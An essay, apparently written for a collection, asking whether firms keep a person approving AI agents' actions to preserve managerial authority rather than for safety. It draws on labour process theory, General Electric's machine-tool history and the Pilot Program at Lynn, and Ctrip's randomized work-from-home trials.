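# Whether organizations keep humans in the loop to preserve managerial control rather than for safety

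## Why a firm might keep a person in charge of an AI system

Companies that give office work to AI systems often keep a person at the last step. For example, a company might use an AI agent to pay a supplier. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps without being told how to do each one. The agent reads the supplier's invoice, compares it with the order, fills in the bank details and queues the payment. The money stays in the company's account until a manager reviews the entry and releases it.

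Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, which means the automated system cannot complete the action until a person approves it. The company could instead use a human on the loop, where the agent sends payments by itself while a clerk watches the list and steps in when something looks wrong. If the clerk is distracted, a bad payment can go through, whereas a payment that needs a manager's approval waits for it even when the payment is good.

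The most obvious reason for a firm to have a manager approve an AI system's actions is that managers catch mistakes, and this may be the real reason. But managers have at times rejected ways of working that raised output while leaving them less able to direct or watch their staff. That history raises the possibility that the approval step protects the manager's authority more than the company's money. Customers, insurers and regulators take comfort from hearing that a person approves what an AI system does, and that comfort may be misplaced if the person is there mainly to keep a department head important.

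### Three motives behind one click

A company that has a manager approve an AI system's payments has a safety motive if it expects the manager to catch or limit harmful errors, such as a forged invoice, a misplaced decimal point or an account number swapped by a fraudster. It has a compliance motive if it requires approval because the law, an insurer or a court expects someone to be responsible for the payment, and it can want that person's signature without expecting them to catch anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a review of how people supervise automated systems, Manheim and Homewood (2025) note that legal purposes sometimes require a person who is accountable as well as involved, and that good supervision does not guarantee accountability.

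The control motive is the wish to preserve someone's authority, status or ability to see the work. It concerns managerial control, which is managers' power to decide how the work proceeds, watch it and correct whoever does it. For example, a manager who releases payments learns which suppliers the company uses and what they charge, can withhold a payment, and remains someone colleagues have to ask. Manheim and Homewood use "control" differently, for measures that keep an AI system itself within limits before or while it runs, and a firm can have a great deal of managerial control with very little control of this kind.

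A firm may require a person to approve an AI system's payments for three reasons at once. The finance director wants to stop fraud, the auditor wants a named signatory, and the head of purchasing wants to keep deciding who gets paid first. All three would defend the approval step, and could do so on safety grounds.

People also use the reassuring phrase "human control" for quite different aims, so it is a poor guide to what they want. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared 2,733 posts and comments from two Reddit communities that formed around AI agents in January 2026. In the community of people who set up and ran their own agents, discussion of human control was about permissions, resource limits and ways to undo an action. In the community around a social network where agents post and humans mostly watch, it was about whether an agent's words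 were legitimate and who was accountable for them. A single analyst sorted the topics into themes, and the people studied were users and builders rather than firms, so the study doesn't show what companies want.

### Labour process theory

Labour process theory, which Harry Braverman began in 1974, most fully develops the idea that managers organize work partly to keep control of it. The theory starts from the fact that an employer buys a worker's hours, but the employment contract leaves open how much work the worker will do in them. Paul Thompson (2009) argues in *Labour Process Theory and Critical Management Studies* that the market alone cannot settle how much work a wage buys, so managers need some means of settling it. He calls this need a "control imperative".

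Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* draws heavily on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who devised "scientific management" around the start of the twentieth century. Taylor complained that managers had to leave the details of the work to skilled workers, who knew their trades better than any manager could. In Braverman's account of Taylor's remedy, managers collect what the workers know and concentrate it in a planning office away from the shop floor. They then use it to give each worker a task, planned at least a day ahead, that fixes both the method and the time. Braverman calls this the separation of conception (planning) from execution (doing). Production now happens twice, once on paper in the office and once on the floor, and Braverman compares the shop to a hand "watched, corrected, and controlled by a distant brain".

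Braverman thought employers gained both control and cheaper labour from this. Taylor wrote that the full possibilities of the system would be realized only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines, at lower wages. Taylor also told a committee of Congress that a workman who found a quicker method had every reason to keep it secret, and argued in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that no gang would volunteer a method that put seven of its eight men out of work. Workers can bargain with methods only they know, and they lose that advantage when a planning office works out the methods instead.

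Much of this argument rests on Taylor's own account of his aims, which is good evidence of one reformer's intentions but weaker evidence of what employers at large did. In *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, a survey of the field, Smith finds that the claim that skills declined fits Britain and the United States better than some other countries, and treats the loss of skill as one tendency among several. Survey research that Smith cites also found that workers' skills were rising, but that this did not guarantee them more influence over their jobs.

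Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), described three ways employers control workers. Under simple control, the owner of a small shop watches the staff and rewards or punishes them at will. Technical control works through machinery. An assembly line, for example, sets the pace and keeps each worker at a station, so a foreman has less of this to do. Bureaucratic control works through job descriptions, written rules, pay grades and the prospect of promotion. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) applies Edwards's scheme to software and sets out the tasks that any system of control has to perform: directing the work, evaluating it, and disciplining the people who do it.

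The payment click has elements of each type of control. The software will not send money without it, a written policy requires a senior manager to sign for payments above a set sum, and the manager can still refuse on a hunch. *Edwards revisited*, a case study of a British call centre, similarly reports that management there combined technical and bureaucratic control, which Edwards had treated as distinct. Paul Edwards and Andy Hodder (2022), in *Conflict and control in the contemporary workplace*, object that tidy types of control leave out consent, which even an autocratic manager needs to some degree.

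Andrew Friedman, a contemporary of Richard Edwards, argued that employers often get more out of workers by controlling them less closely and letting them organize their own routines and use their initiative. He called this strategy responsible autonomy. In a short teaching note, *Evaluation of deskilling thesis*, C. H. Thompson (2018) gives the example of schoolteachers, who differ in how they teach, mark and give feedback. Smith argues that rigid control is expensive and can backfire, especially with skilled staff, and that employers do better by appealing to career, professional values and trust. Keeping a human on the loop looks somewhat like responsible autonomy for machines, except that machines have no career or professional values to appeal to.

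Not everyone in the school accepts that managers mainly want control. Cohen (1987), in *A Labour Process to Nowhere?*, argued that Braverman's successors had missed his point, which was that the pursuit of profit shapes the organization of work under capitalism and control is secondary. Paul Thompson (2010), in *The capitalist labour process*, largely agrees. The underlying aim is to make labour cheaper, which may mean reducing the skill jobs require or moving into an industry with more skilled workers. Firms may also delegate day-to-day power to teams. Knowing that a firm needs some control is therefore not enough to predict which kind it will choose.

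This objection divides the control motive into two. Managers may want control because they expect it to protect profits, in which case they should give it up once it no longer does. Or they may want it for themselves, at the owners' expense. Only managers who value control for its own sake would keep refusing a method they knew to be more profitable.

### Two predictions from one theory

A control-reducing technology raises output or lowers cost but leaves managers less able to direct or watch the work. It can be a way of working as well as a machine, and possible examples include working from home and a General Electric experiment that gave machine operators more say. If a firm turned down such technologies because it valued control, and that preference lasts, we should expect it to be slow to let AI agents act by themselves and to keep a person approving what they do.

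Managers may want a person in charge of an AI system because it can do work they never see, such as settling accounts with forty suppliers overnight. Watching the system work would not always help. Manheim and Homewood discuss AI systems that alter the code of complex software. Automated tests can check the changes, but a person who watches them in real time learns little, because even the programmers who maintain the software often cannot tell what a change will do.

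Braverman's account also supports the opposite forecast. In a passage that Smith quotes, Braverman describes an employer's ideal organization, in which nothing depends on the worker's basic skills, rules and lists codify everything, and the worker "becomes an interchangeable part". An AI agent comes closer to being such a part than any machinist did. It has no union and no trade secrets to bargain with, and the employer can copy it, swap it for a rival product and log each step it takes. On this view, the managers who care most about control would adopt AI sooner than others, to replace workers who can resist.

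The disagreement depends on how an AI agent affects a manager's control over the work, and the evidence is mixed. Kellogg and colleagues describe software that lets employers record and rate workers more comprehensively and quickly than earlier technology allowed. They also list opacity among its features. A manager may have a complete log of what an agent did without knowing why the agent did it.

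A manager's rank probably matters too. A chief executive who replaces a department with AI agents gets a workforce that answers directly to them, while the head of that department loses their staff and most of the reason for their job. Braverman noticed that junior supervisors, like the workers under them, often carried out plans more or less blindly. A firm where the chief executive chooses the technology might therefore behave differently from one where department heads can block it.

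A firm also chooses separately how quickly to adopt AI and how closely to supervise it. A firm that wants to keep control could buy AI agents early, dismiss staff, and then make a senior manager approve everything the agents do. Such a firm would supervise AI closely, as forecast, but would not adopt it slowly. Figures on how quickly firms adopt AI therefore cannot, on their own, show how much freedom they give it.

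### When the approval step is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to show how the motives would come apart in practice. The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are inventions. A firm keeps the approval step if, for each payment:

*expected harm averted + legal value + value placed on authority > cost in wages and delay*

The expected harm that review averts is the chance that a payment is wrong, times the share of wrong payments that review stops, times the loss from a wrong payment. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of the share that review stops, which is coverage times detection times remediation. Here, coverage is the share of payments somebody reviews, detection is the share of errors the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of noticed errors that somebody corrects.

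Suppose the manager reviews every payment, notices half of the wrong ones and always stops those. Review then stops 1 × 0.5 × 1, or half, of the wrong payments. Each wrong payment loses $400. Reviewing a payment costs $4, with $3 for three minutes of the manager's time and $1 for the delay. Having a responsible person on record is worth $1. One firm places no value on the manager's authority, and another values it at $5 a payment. Review averts 0.05 × 0.5 × $400 = $10 of expected harm per payment at an error rate of 5%, but only 20 cents at 0.1%.

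| Error rate | Value placed on authority | Harm averted | Legal value | Total benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 | $4.00 | Keep |
| 5% | $5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $16.00 | $4.00 | Keep |
| 0.1% | $0 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $4.00 | Drop |
| 0.1% | $5 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $6.20 | $4.00 | Keep |

When the agent gets 5% of payments wrong, an outsider cannot tell the two firms apart. The firm that cares only about harm and law stops reviewing ordinary payments once the error rate falls below 1.5%. The firm that also values authority would keep reviewing them even if the agent made no errors, because the $5 it assigns to authority is more than the review costs.

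A firm concerned with safety need not abolish review. Leaving aside its legal value, review pays for itself at a 5% error rate whenever a wrong payment would lose more than $160. At a 0.1% error rate, the threshold rises to $8,000. The manager can then stop checking stationery bills and spend the time on first transfers to unfamiliar accounts. As errors fall, review kept for safety should shrink or move towards risky actions, while review kept for control should stay the same.

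Legal requirements can make it hard to tell whether a firm keeps a person in charge to preserve authority. If the legal value rises from $1 to $5, a firm with no interest in authority also keeps every click at every error rate. A change in the law would distinguish the two motives, since a firm that only wants to comply should drop the step once nobody requires it.

A firm can also have genuine safety reasons for keeping a review step that looks wasteful. If it has just installed an agent, it does not know the agent's error rate, and review can help measure it. This reason should weaken as records build up, if the firm keeps them. Some firms face a small chance of an enormous loss and cannot tell in advance which action will cause it, so they have reason to check every action. But reviewers may get worse as errors become rare. Manheim and Homewood list boredom, routine and alert fatigue among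 the ways human checks fail. If the manager notices only one wrong payment in five, the harm averted at the 0.1% error rate drops from 20 cents to 8.

It also matters who gets the $5. If the manager enjoys the authority while the shareholders pay for the delay, the company can keep the step even though it loses money on it. If the $5 stands for profits the company expects from being able to redirect its spending quickly, then Cohen is right about that company, and control is another means to profit.

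### Signs that separate the motives

Firms seldom write down why they keep a person in charge of an AI system, and when they do, they tend to cite safety. Outsiders therefore have to infer the motives from how the human review operates.

Which actions a firm reviews can indicate why it keeps a person in charge. A firm worried about harm will concentrate on actions that are large, unusual or hard to reverse, and will review others less as the agent's record improves. A firm concerned with compliance would be expected to review the actions named in a statute or an insurance policy and few others. Review that follows the organization chart, so that everything from one department goes to its head whatever the amount, suggests that the motive is to preserve managers' authority.

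Reviewers also need time and skill. Manheim and Homewood's conditions for effective human control include attention, training, suitable incentives and an intelligible system. They also describe arrangements that include people merely "to check a box", with no room for their judgment. A manager who must clear 200 payments in an hour has eighteen seconds for each. Such haste suggests that the firm's motive isn't safety, but it doesn't prove it, because many firms want safety and pursue it badly. Nor does it show whether the firm wanted a signature or a display of rank.

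Stop authority is the power to halt a process at once without asking a superior. A firm that wants to limit harm has reason to give this power to whoever is likely to see trouble first, who may be a junior clerk. A firm guarding its hierarchy will reserve it for senior people, and a firm concerned about court cases will want one named officer to hold it. Restricting the power is not clear evidence of either motive, though, because needless stops are expensive and a firm may simply want to avoid them.

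Finally, whether a firm measures what review catches is some evidence of why it keeps the click. At little cost, the company can log how often managers reject a payment and why, and can add deliberately faulty invoices to the queue to see how many get through. A firm that relies on the click for safety has good reason to want these figures, while one that keeps it for authority or for the law has little to gain from learning that its managers catch almost nothing. A missing count is only weak evidence, though, since Manheim and Homewood point out that firms in general have incentives not to look very hard for their own failures. There is much stronger evidence that safety is not the reason if a firm has the figures, can see that review stops almost nothing, and leaves the click unchanged.

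## General Electric's machine tools, 1947 to 1979

David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools, argues that American managers passed over a cheap way to automate their machine shops because it left too much power with the workers. Much of the evidence comes from General Electric (GE). The company demonstrated one of the first automatic systems in 1947 and soon dropped it. Two decades later it let a group of machine operators in Lynn, Massachusetts, run their own part of the factory without a foreman, then ended the arrangement. Noble believed GE gave up a better way of working both times to keep managerial control.

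### Two ways to automate a lathe

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. On an ordinary lathe, a machinist reads the blueprint, turns the handwheels and judges how fast and how deep to cut. A lathe that runs by itself needs instructions to replace those judgments.

GE's first solution was record-playback, which two young engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, developed in Schenectady, New York. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat them to within a thousandth of an inch. Holmes and Peaslee also expected users to cut pauses and mistakes out of the tape and run it faster than the machinist had worked, but they had not finished all of these features when they showed the system to customers.

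In numerical control, a programmer in an office studies the blueprint, works out every movement the cutter must make and writes them down as numbers, which go onto a tape that drives the machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a milling machine of this kind in September 1952, with Air Force funding. The programmer has to anticipate everything that will happen at the machine, and early programs for complicated parts took weeks to write, but the machine could cut shapes that no machinist had the skill to make.

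A shop that uses record-playback needs a skilled machinist each time it programs a new part. Numerical control gives that work to programmers, which is close to what Braverman meant by separating planning from doing. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machines in British factories in 1968 and found that machinists had kept control of the work and their old rate of pay only where they recorded the program or set it by hand.

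Managers had less control with record-playback than with numerical control, but no less than they had with an ordinary lathe. If they rejected record-playback for the sake of control, they wanted more control than they already had.

### Why GE dropped record-playback

GE's engineers later said that control mattered to managers. Orrin Livingston, who had advised Holmes and Peaslee, recalled that managers liked numerical control because they could sit in their offices, write down what they wanted and have someone do it, with no need to argue. Earl Troup, another GE engineer, pointed out that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output. Numerical control put management in charge, and Troup asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" A third engineer, John Dutcher, had designed an automatic grinding machine for Bethlehem Steel, whose managers complained that the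 operators decided how many steel rolls to finish in a day.

A strike over wages in 1946 had given GE a recent reason to care about managerial control. The strike closed all its plants, and the company gave in. Lemuel Boulware, who took charge of its labour relations afterwards, reportedly told managers that the employees had got the idea "that they were in the driver's seat", and that this must never happen again.

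The same engineers also remembered more ordinary problems. The system's motors introduced a small error when the tape was made and another when it was played. The equipment had about two hundred electronic tubes, which alarmed people who ran machine shops. GE showed it to the firms that built machine tools, but not to the small shops that might have wanted it. Holmes concluded that "no one wanted it", including GE's own marketing and manufacturing staff. Much of this testimony, including the parts about control, dates from decades after the events.

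Air Force funding offers a rival explanation for the whole episode. *Numerical Control Programming*, an introduction to the technology, gives the usual account that jet engines made combat aircraft faster, the higher stresses required structural parts with more complicated shapes, and those parts were costly to machine. Record-playback could only copy what a machinist could already do. Noble accepts this limit but replies that record-playback could still handle more than 90% of metalworking jobs.

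Customers did not rush to buy numerical control either. In 1955 no aircraft company would risk its own money on it, so the Air Force created a market. It ordered 105 numerically controlled machines, put them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the competing control systems, estimated that public spending on the technology had by then passed $62 million. GE and a partner firm won the orders for the controls on 55 of the 105 machines. Those orders gave GE a good reason to abandon record-playback, even if its managers did not mind who ran the machines.

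Inside the Air Force, the choice seems to have had little to do with unions. Thomas Edwards, the official who first monitored MIT's project, thought record-playback would be much cheaper for machine tools and pressed for it, but eventually left in frustration. His colleague Joseph Columbro recalled that senior officers felt they had already invested too much in numerical control to try something else.

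People connected with MIT also wrote histories. Donald Hunt, the project's historian, said record-playback failed because it was difficult to coordinate movement in more than one direction. Noble answers that numerical control had the same difficulty and received the money to overcome it. J. Francis Reintjes, who published *Numerical Control* (1991), had asked the Air Force in 1955 to pay for more of MIT's work. Histories by people on the winning side call for some caution. Noble's does too, because he writes as an opponent of capitalism and says its goal "has always been domination".

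### Ford's programmers and General Motors' robots

A trial at Ford is better evidence about control than anything at GE's laboratory, because the machines stayed the same and only the programmers changed. Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor at Ford's tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan, taught two machinists in a few hours to program numerically controlled milling machines with a calculator and a tape punch. The machinists and the programming office, which used a computer, each wrote programs for the same three parts. The machinists' programs cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time.

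For the next year and a half, machinists wrote all the shop's programs for straight cuts. As contract talks approached, the United Auto Workers, the union at Ford, insisted that its members keep the programming. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to go back to the computer. In 1972 Kuhn tried again with a method closer to record-playback. He traced a cast of a car part with a measuring probe and had a tape ready in ten minutes. Ford stopped that project too.

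The comparison covered only three parts, and the account comes from Kuhn, who had an interest in defending his method. Ford might also have expected that giving the union a claim to programming would eventually cost more in pay and disputes at other plants than the cheaper tapes would save. Control would then be a means to profit, consistent with Cohen's criticism of labour process theory. Still, Ford had used the cheaper method for eighteen months, and the timing suggests that Ford stopped because of the union's claim rather than a technical fault.

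Managers did accept record-playback in robots. Joseph Engelberger's company, Unimation, built its first robot in 1958 and made its first sale, to General Motors, in 1961. A worker guided the robot's arm through a job such as spot welding, and the arm repeated the movements. Some managers objected that workers would program the robots to go slowly. But Engelberger had found numerical control far too expensive and difficult for robots, so a customer who wanted a robot had to let somebody teach it by hand. Managers bought the robots even if they disliked this loss of control.

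B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die firm in Michigan, raised a different doubt about Noble's account in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984. Kuttner wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make parts in small batches to order. Most of these firms had fewer than ten employees. They had bought the machines because programming suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and Kuttner had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. In such a shop the machinist also plans the cuts, so the new technology requires more skill from that person.

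The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a trade survey from 1983. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of all machine tools and 60% of the numerically controlled ones, so small firms could not have had close to 90%. But Fallows agreed with part of the complaint. He admired Noble's history of the machines but was not persuaded that they almost inevitably strip workers of skill. The survey also does not show that large plants, where managers had most reason to worry about unions, held more than their share of the new machines by 1983. But prices had fallen by then, and the early buyers were large firms spending the Air Force's money.

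### Trouble at Lynn

GE itself used numerically controlled lathes to make aircraft engines at its River Works in Lynn, which employed about ten thousand industrial workers. Managers believed that the new lathes needed little skill and put their operators two pay grades below the people who ran ordinary lathes. The operators replied that they had to watch for worn tools and uneven castings, adjust the machine during the cut and catch the programmers' mistakes. New programs nearly always contained mistakes. After a 28-day strike in early 1965, GE agreed to pay the operators the same rate as those who ran ordinary lathes.

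Production remained poor. The machines broke down often, the programs were unreliable and the area had the highest scrap rate in the plant. Operators could turn a dial to slow the cutting. They did this sometimes to protect the part and sometimes to protect themselves from a faster pace. Managers pressed them harder. Some operators answered, "If you treat us like button-pushers, we'll work like button-pushers." They stopped doing small repairs and at times would not step in even to prevent a crash.

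By 1968 GE's aircraft engine business had fifty-two numerically controlled machines, which had cost more than $5 million, and it planned to double that number. A team of managers studied the trouble at Lynn and blamed it mostly on how managers had designed the jobs. Operators had no say in anything beyond the machine, and they felt the company treated them as irresponsible. The team proposed an experiment, which became the Pilot Program.

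### The Pilot Program

The program began in the autumn of 1968 with seven lathes and twenty-one volunteers, who worked in three shifts. They had leaders from the shop floor but no foreman, and they could choose when to eat lunch. Shifts overlapped by eighteen minutes so that operators could pass on what they knew. GE paid them a 10% bonus.

Managers also planned to use the bonus to make the loss of piecework, under which workers earn by the part, easier to accept. GE was about to abolish piecework for some 120 of the best-paid people in the Lynn engine plant, and managers planned to present the two changes together so that these workers would hope for new and higher rates. The union saw the connection immediately. From the start it wanted the bonus to become a permanent rate and to spread to the rest of the building, including the people who had lost piecework.

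At first the operators repaired the fixtures that held parts in place, corrected tapes with the programmers, inspected their own work and helped maintenance staff find faults. GE had left the limits of the job vague, and the operators complained that managers still would not let them run it. In June 1970, after heated negotiations, GE removed the remaining shop manager and let the group schedule production, assign the work and refuse bad parts from the department that supplied them. The operators took on nearly all the administration but refused to discipline one another.

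In 1971 GE extended the program to about sixty people, everyone who worked on numerical control in the area. The original members received a 16% bonus and the newcomers 10%. Don Sorenson, a manager at company headquarters, soon sent Lynn a list of worries. He asked what it would mean in the long run to delegate managers' responsibilities to hourly workers, "especially in a unionized plant", and whether GE was paying too much.

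GE repeatedly declined the union's requests to expand the program and settle the rate. In March 1974 the company announced that it would withdraw, and seven people walked out sick. A new plant manager, D. W. Cameron, then agreed to continue the program on a trial basis, but on terms that removed most of what made it different. Foremen came back on every shift, lunch breaks became fixed, and the foremen decided whether shifts would overlap. Output and attendance got worse under the new terms.

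GE gave notice in February 1975. "Definitely the goals have not been met," the company told the union, adding that it "cannot manage this type of operation". The agreement that ended the program took effect on April 7. GE would withdraw the bonuses gradually until 1979, but anyone who took part in a slowdown could lose theirs at once.

### Did the program work?

Nobody can now say how much the Pilot Program changed output, scrap or machine use. The union asked for starting figures in 1968, and GE said it had none to give. The engines and parts also changed during the program. The surviving evidence is a series of judgments by people with different interests.

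| Date | Who judged | Machine use or output | Scrap and quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1969 | Lynn managers, in interviews | Some saw a big improvement, others none | Opinions ranged from improved to "lousy" | No figure |
| February 1971 | Austin De Groat, the program's manager | Operators not "significantly more productive" | No figure | Net saving of $190,000, on 1970 figures |
| June 1972 | R. D. Grimes, a General Motors executive | Better use of machines | Less scrap and rework | Better, but managers could not prove it |
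| July 1972 | GE's negotiators | No improvement | No change | No significant fall in labour cost |
| March 1974 | A GE manager | No figure | Less scrap "for a while" | Program cost $800,000 a year |

Grimes was an outsider with no stake in the quarrel at Lynn, so the observations from this visit to the plant are useful evidence. Grimes reported that the area was no longer a bottleneck and that grievances had stopped, but also that absence was rising and some workers seemed to be abusing their freedom. De Groat, who sympathized with the operators, said openly that the company neither loaded the machines properly nor had a good way to measure the results.

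The company based its complaint about machine use on tape time, the share of recorded working hours during which the tape was running the machine. An operator who interrupts the tape to check a cut lowers this figure, even if the check saves the part. For example, suppose two operators have lathes that each turn out one part per hour of tape. One runs the tape for 36 hours out of 40 and scraps nine parts. The other stops more often, runs it for 32 hours and scraps two. The first operator has the higher tape time, 90% to 80%, but makes only 27 good parts to the second's 30.

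The bonuses alone are also unlikely to have cost $800,000. That comes to more than $13,000 for each of about sixty workers, and a 16% bonus would reach that amount only on wages above $80,000 a year. The estimate must have included other costs, but the account gives no breakdown.

*Forces of Production* reports that output, quality and machine use fell sharply after the program ended, but again gives no figures. Even if they did fall, that would not prove that self-management had been more productive than a well-run shop with foremen, because workers who had just lost a job they valued, and saw that they were losing their bonus too, had reason to do less.

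### Pay or power

Noble concludes that GE "knowingly" gave up profitable production to preserve its power. There is a good case that pay mattered as well. Other GE unions, from Ohio to Georgia, had become interested in the program, and a bonus that was affordable for sixty people could become expensive if thousands claimed it. In 1972 GE's negotiators even suggested that a department could work without foremen so long as the rate of pay did not change, which would be odd if the company's overriding aim was to keep foremen on the floor.

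The 1974 trial, however, suggests that money was not GE's only objection. GE brought back the foremen and set fixed lunch breaks, but it kept paying the bonuses. If money had been the only issue, it could have tried cutting the bonus and leaving the operators alone. One participant recalled that some of them would have given up the money to keep the foreman out. GE may have feared that an immediate pay cut would cause another strike, and it later used the remaining bonuses to discourage slowdowns. But a wish to avoid unrest does not explain why GE took away the operators' freedom first.

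The evidence can't support the word "knowingly". Lynn's managers had figures, though poor ones, that showed no gain, and a manager who believed them could have ended the program without thinking that this sacrificed profit. Noble concedes in a footnote that the program's profitability is his own belief. But GE's choice of tape time as the measure was hardly neutral. By that measure, a machine was well used when it followed the tape programmed by the office and badly used when an operator intervened, and GE kept using it after the union had explained its flaws.

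Managers also disagreed about the program. Local managers at Lynn designed it, defended it to headquarters and found a loophole in company rules to pay for it. First-line supervisors feared for their jobs, and planners and quality staff resented workers who took over some of their duties. Headquarters worried about pay scales and about what unions elsewhere would demand.

A similar mixture appears in Noble's brief account of a General Foods dog food factory in Topeka, Kansas, where teams made many of the decisions and team leaders replaced foremen. Over four years unit costs fell by 5%, and the company saved $1 million a year. *Business Week* reported that the system had become "too threatening to too many people". Personnel managers objected that teams were choosing new staff, and engineers objected that workers were doing engineering. The managers and engineers were protecting their own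 positions, and doing so may not have served the owners.

Noble, relying on the writer Seymour Melman, says that General Foods ended the system. The details he quotes from Melman are that by 1977 the company discouraged publicity and kept business reporters out of the plant. A company can do both without disbanding its teams, so Topeka is better evidence that managers resented the system than that they abolished it.

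### The automation that managers wanted

After the Pilot Program, GE again doubled the numerical control equipment at Lynn, linked the machines to a central computer system, and announced that it intended to replace at least half of its hourly workers with robots. Managers who would not let operators run a department were eager to buy automation that was supposed to make operators less important. This fits the forecast, drawn from Braverman, that firms worried about control would adopt AI early.

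These managers also did not try to preserve human intervention for its own sake. The operator of a numerically controlled lathe was a human on the loop, who could intervene by using the speed dial. In several American factories, operators routinely set the dial to 70 or 80% of the programmed speed, and managers responded by programming the machines to run too fast. Some managers locked the dial, although the quality of the parts fell. At Hamilton Standard, an aircraft parts maker, managers installed switches that disconnected the dial without telling the operators, who kept turning it to no effect.

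Numerical control appealed to managers because the machine was supposed to follow a program written in the office. An AI agent works out many of its own steps, so a manager who replaces an independent machinist with one may not gain the control that GE's managers hoped to get from the lathe.

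## Working from home: the experiments and the managers who doubted them

General Electric had no baseline figures for its Pilot Program, so nobody can tell what the company lost by ending it. The evidence on working from home is far better. One Chinese travel company has twice used employees' birthdays to decide at random who could work at home, then compared them with colleagues in the office. Economists have also followed thousands of other firms. Managers resisted home working for decades. If it was inefficient, they lost nothing by refusing it, and their refusal would be a poor guide to how they will treat AI agents.

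### Slow growth before 2020

Jack Nilles, an American engineer, coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973. He proposed that office workers use telecommunications to do their jobs at home or in a small office nearby instead of driving into the city. Very few did so over the next forty years. *Does Working from Home Work* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2014) puts the share of American employees who worked mainly from home at 0.75% in 1980 and 2.4% in 2010. Wladawsky-Berger (2021) puts it at 4% in 2018, counting people who worked at home at least three days a week. During the pandemic, between April and December 2020, Americans did about half of their paid hours at home.

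Fast home internet and reliable video calls arrived late, which explains some of the delay but not why firms in the same business made opposite choices. In the early 2010s, all of JetBlue's call-centre staff worked from home, American Airlines allowed none of its call-centre staff to do so, and United Airlines had a mixture.

The Club Troppo blog post *Working from home* (2013) suggests that managers' doubts were partly about supervision. In much office work, a manager cannot see how hard people are trying but can easily see who is absent.

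Managers were more willing to let other managers work at home than to let ordinary staff do so. In a survey of more than 3,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 2012 and 2013, Bloom and colleagues found that American, British and German firms allowed almost half of their managers to work at home at least occasionally. At Ctrip, the travel company that ran the two trials, managers had sometimes arranged to work at home before the first trial, but ordinary staff could not. Firms may trust managers more because they can judge them by results, but the difference is also consistent with freedom from supervision being a privilege of rank.

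### The call-centre trial

Ctrip, later renamed Trip.com, employed 16,000 people at the time of the first trial. Office rents in Shanghai were rising quickly, and about half of Ctrip's call-centre staff left every year. Working from home might help with both problems. But managers feared that the staff, most of them young, would shirk without a supervisor nearby, so the company tested the idea first.

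The trial covered the airfare and hotel departments of the Shanghai call centre. Of 994 employees, 503 volunteered. Half of the volunteers qualified, because they had worked there for at least six months and had broadband and a room to themselves at home. James Liang, Ctrip's co-founder and chairman, held a public draw to decide who would work from home, and it selected those with even-numbered birthdays. For nine months from December 2010, they worked at home four days a week while the other qualified volunteers stayed in the office. Both groups had the same equipment, shifts, tasks and pay scheme.

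The home workers handled 13% more calls a week, mostly because they spent about 9% more minutes on the phone. They took shorter breaks and fewer sick days, and started on time more often. They also answered slightly more calls per minute, which they attributed to the quiet. Quality did not fall, as measured by the share of calls that led to an order and by a separate team's scores for a random sample of calls. Over the nine months, 17% of the home workers quit, compared with 35% of the office group.

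The office group's output matched that of similar employees at Ctrip's other call centre, in Nan Tong, which took no part in the trial. This suggests that the gap between the home and office groups didn't arise because office workers slacked off in disappointment after losing the lottery.

Ctrip estimated that it gained about $1,900 a year from each home worker. Around $1,400 came from savings on office space and equipment, $260 from lower turnover and $230 from better performance. Home working would therefore have saved the company money even if performance had not improved.

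When the trial ended, Ctrip let qualified staff in the two departments choose where to work. About half of the home workers went back to the office, many because they were lonely. Those who had done badly at home were the most likely to return, so home workers' advantage over office workers grew to 22%.

Ctrip's managers kept much of their control over employees who worked from home. Team leaders could no longer walk the aisles to watch staff, but the company's database still recorded how many calls each person took and how long they spent on the phone, and leaders could print a report on their team every day. About half of an employee's pay depended on performance. Home working at Ctrip was therefore a mild case of a control-reducing technology.

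### Two days a week at home

Most graduate jobs have no measure of output as clear as calls per week. In 2021 Trip.com considered a hybrid policy that would let its engineers, marketing staff and finance staff work from home two days a week. Bloom, Han and Liang (2022), in *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out*, report that the main obstacle was many managers' fear that employees would underperform at home. Because of that fear, executives ordered a trial instead of adopting the policy outright.

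The trial ran from August 2021 to January 2022 and covered 1,612 people. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, and the rest came in every day. The company first asked for volunteers, but only 518 signed up. It suspected that people were afraid volunteering would make them look unambitious, so it added everyone else in September.

Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) report in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* that 4.8% of the hybrid group quit during the trial, against 7.2% of the office group. The two groups' performance grades did not differ measurably in any of the four half-yearly reviews up to June 2023. The results are consistent with a difference of at most about 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Engineers in the hybrid group also wrote about as much code as those in the office group.

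The managers who worried about shirking were partly right about hours. In the 2022 paper, Bloom and colleagues used building and network records to estimate that people worked about two hours less on a day at home and made up only a little of this time on other days, although they also took fewer days off. A manager who judged staff by their hours would have seen a loss, even though their performance reviews and code showed none.

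Managers were less enthusiastic than other staff at the start, and had less to gain:

| | Managers | Other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 22% | 35% |
| Expected effect on own productivity, before the trial | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| Estimated effect on own productivity, after the trial | +1.0% | +1.6% |
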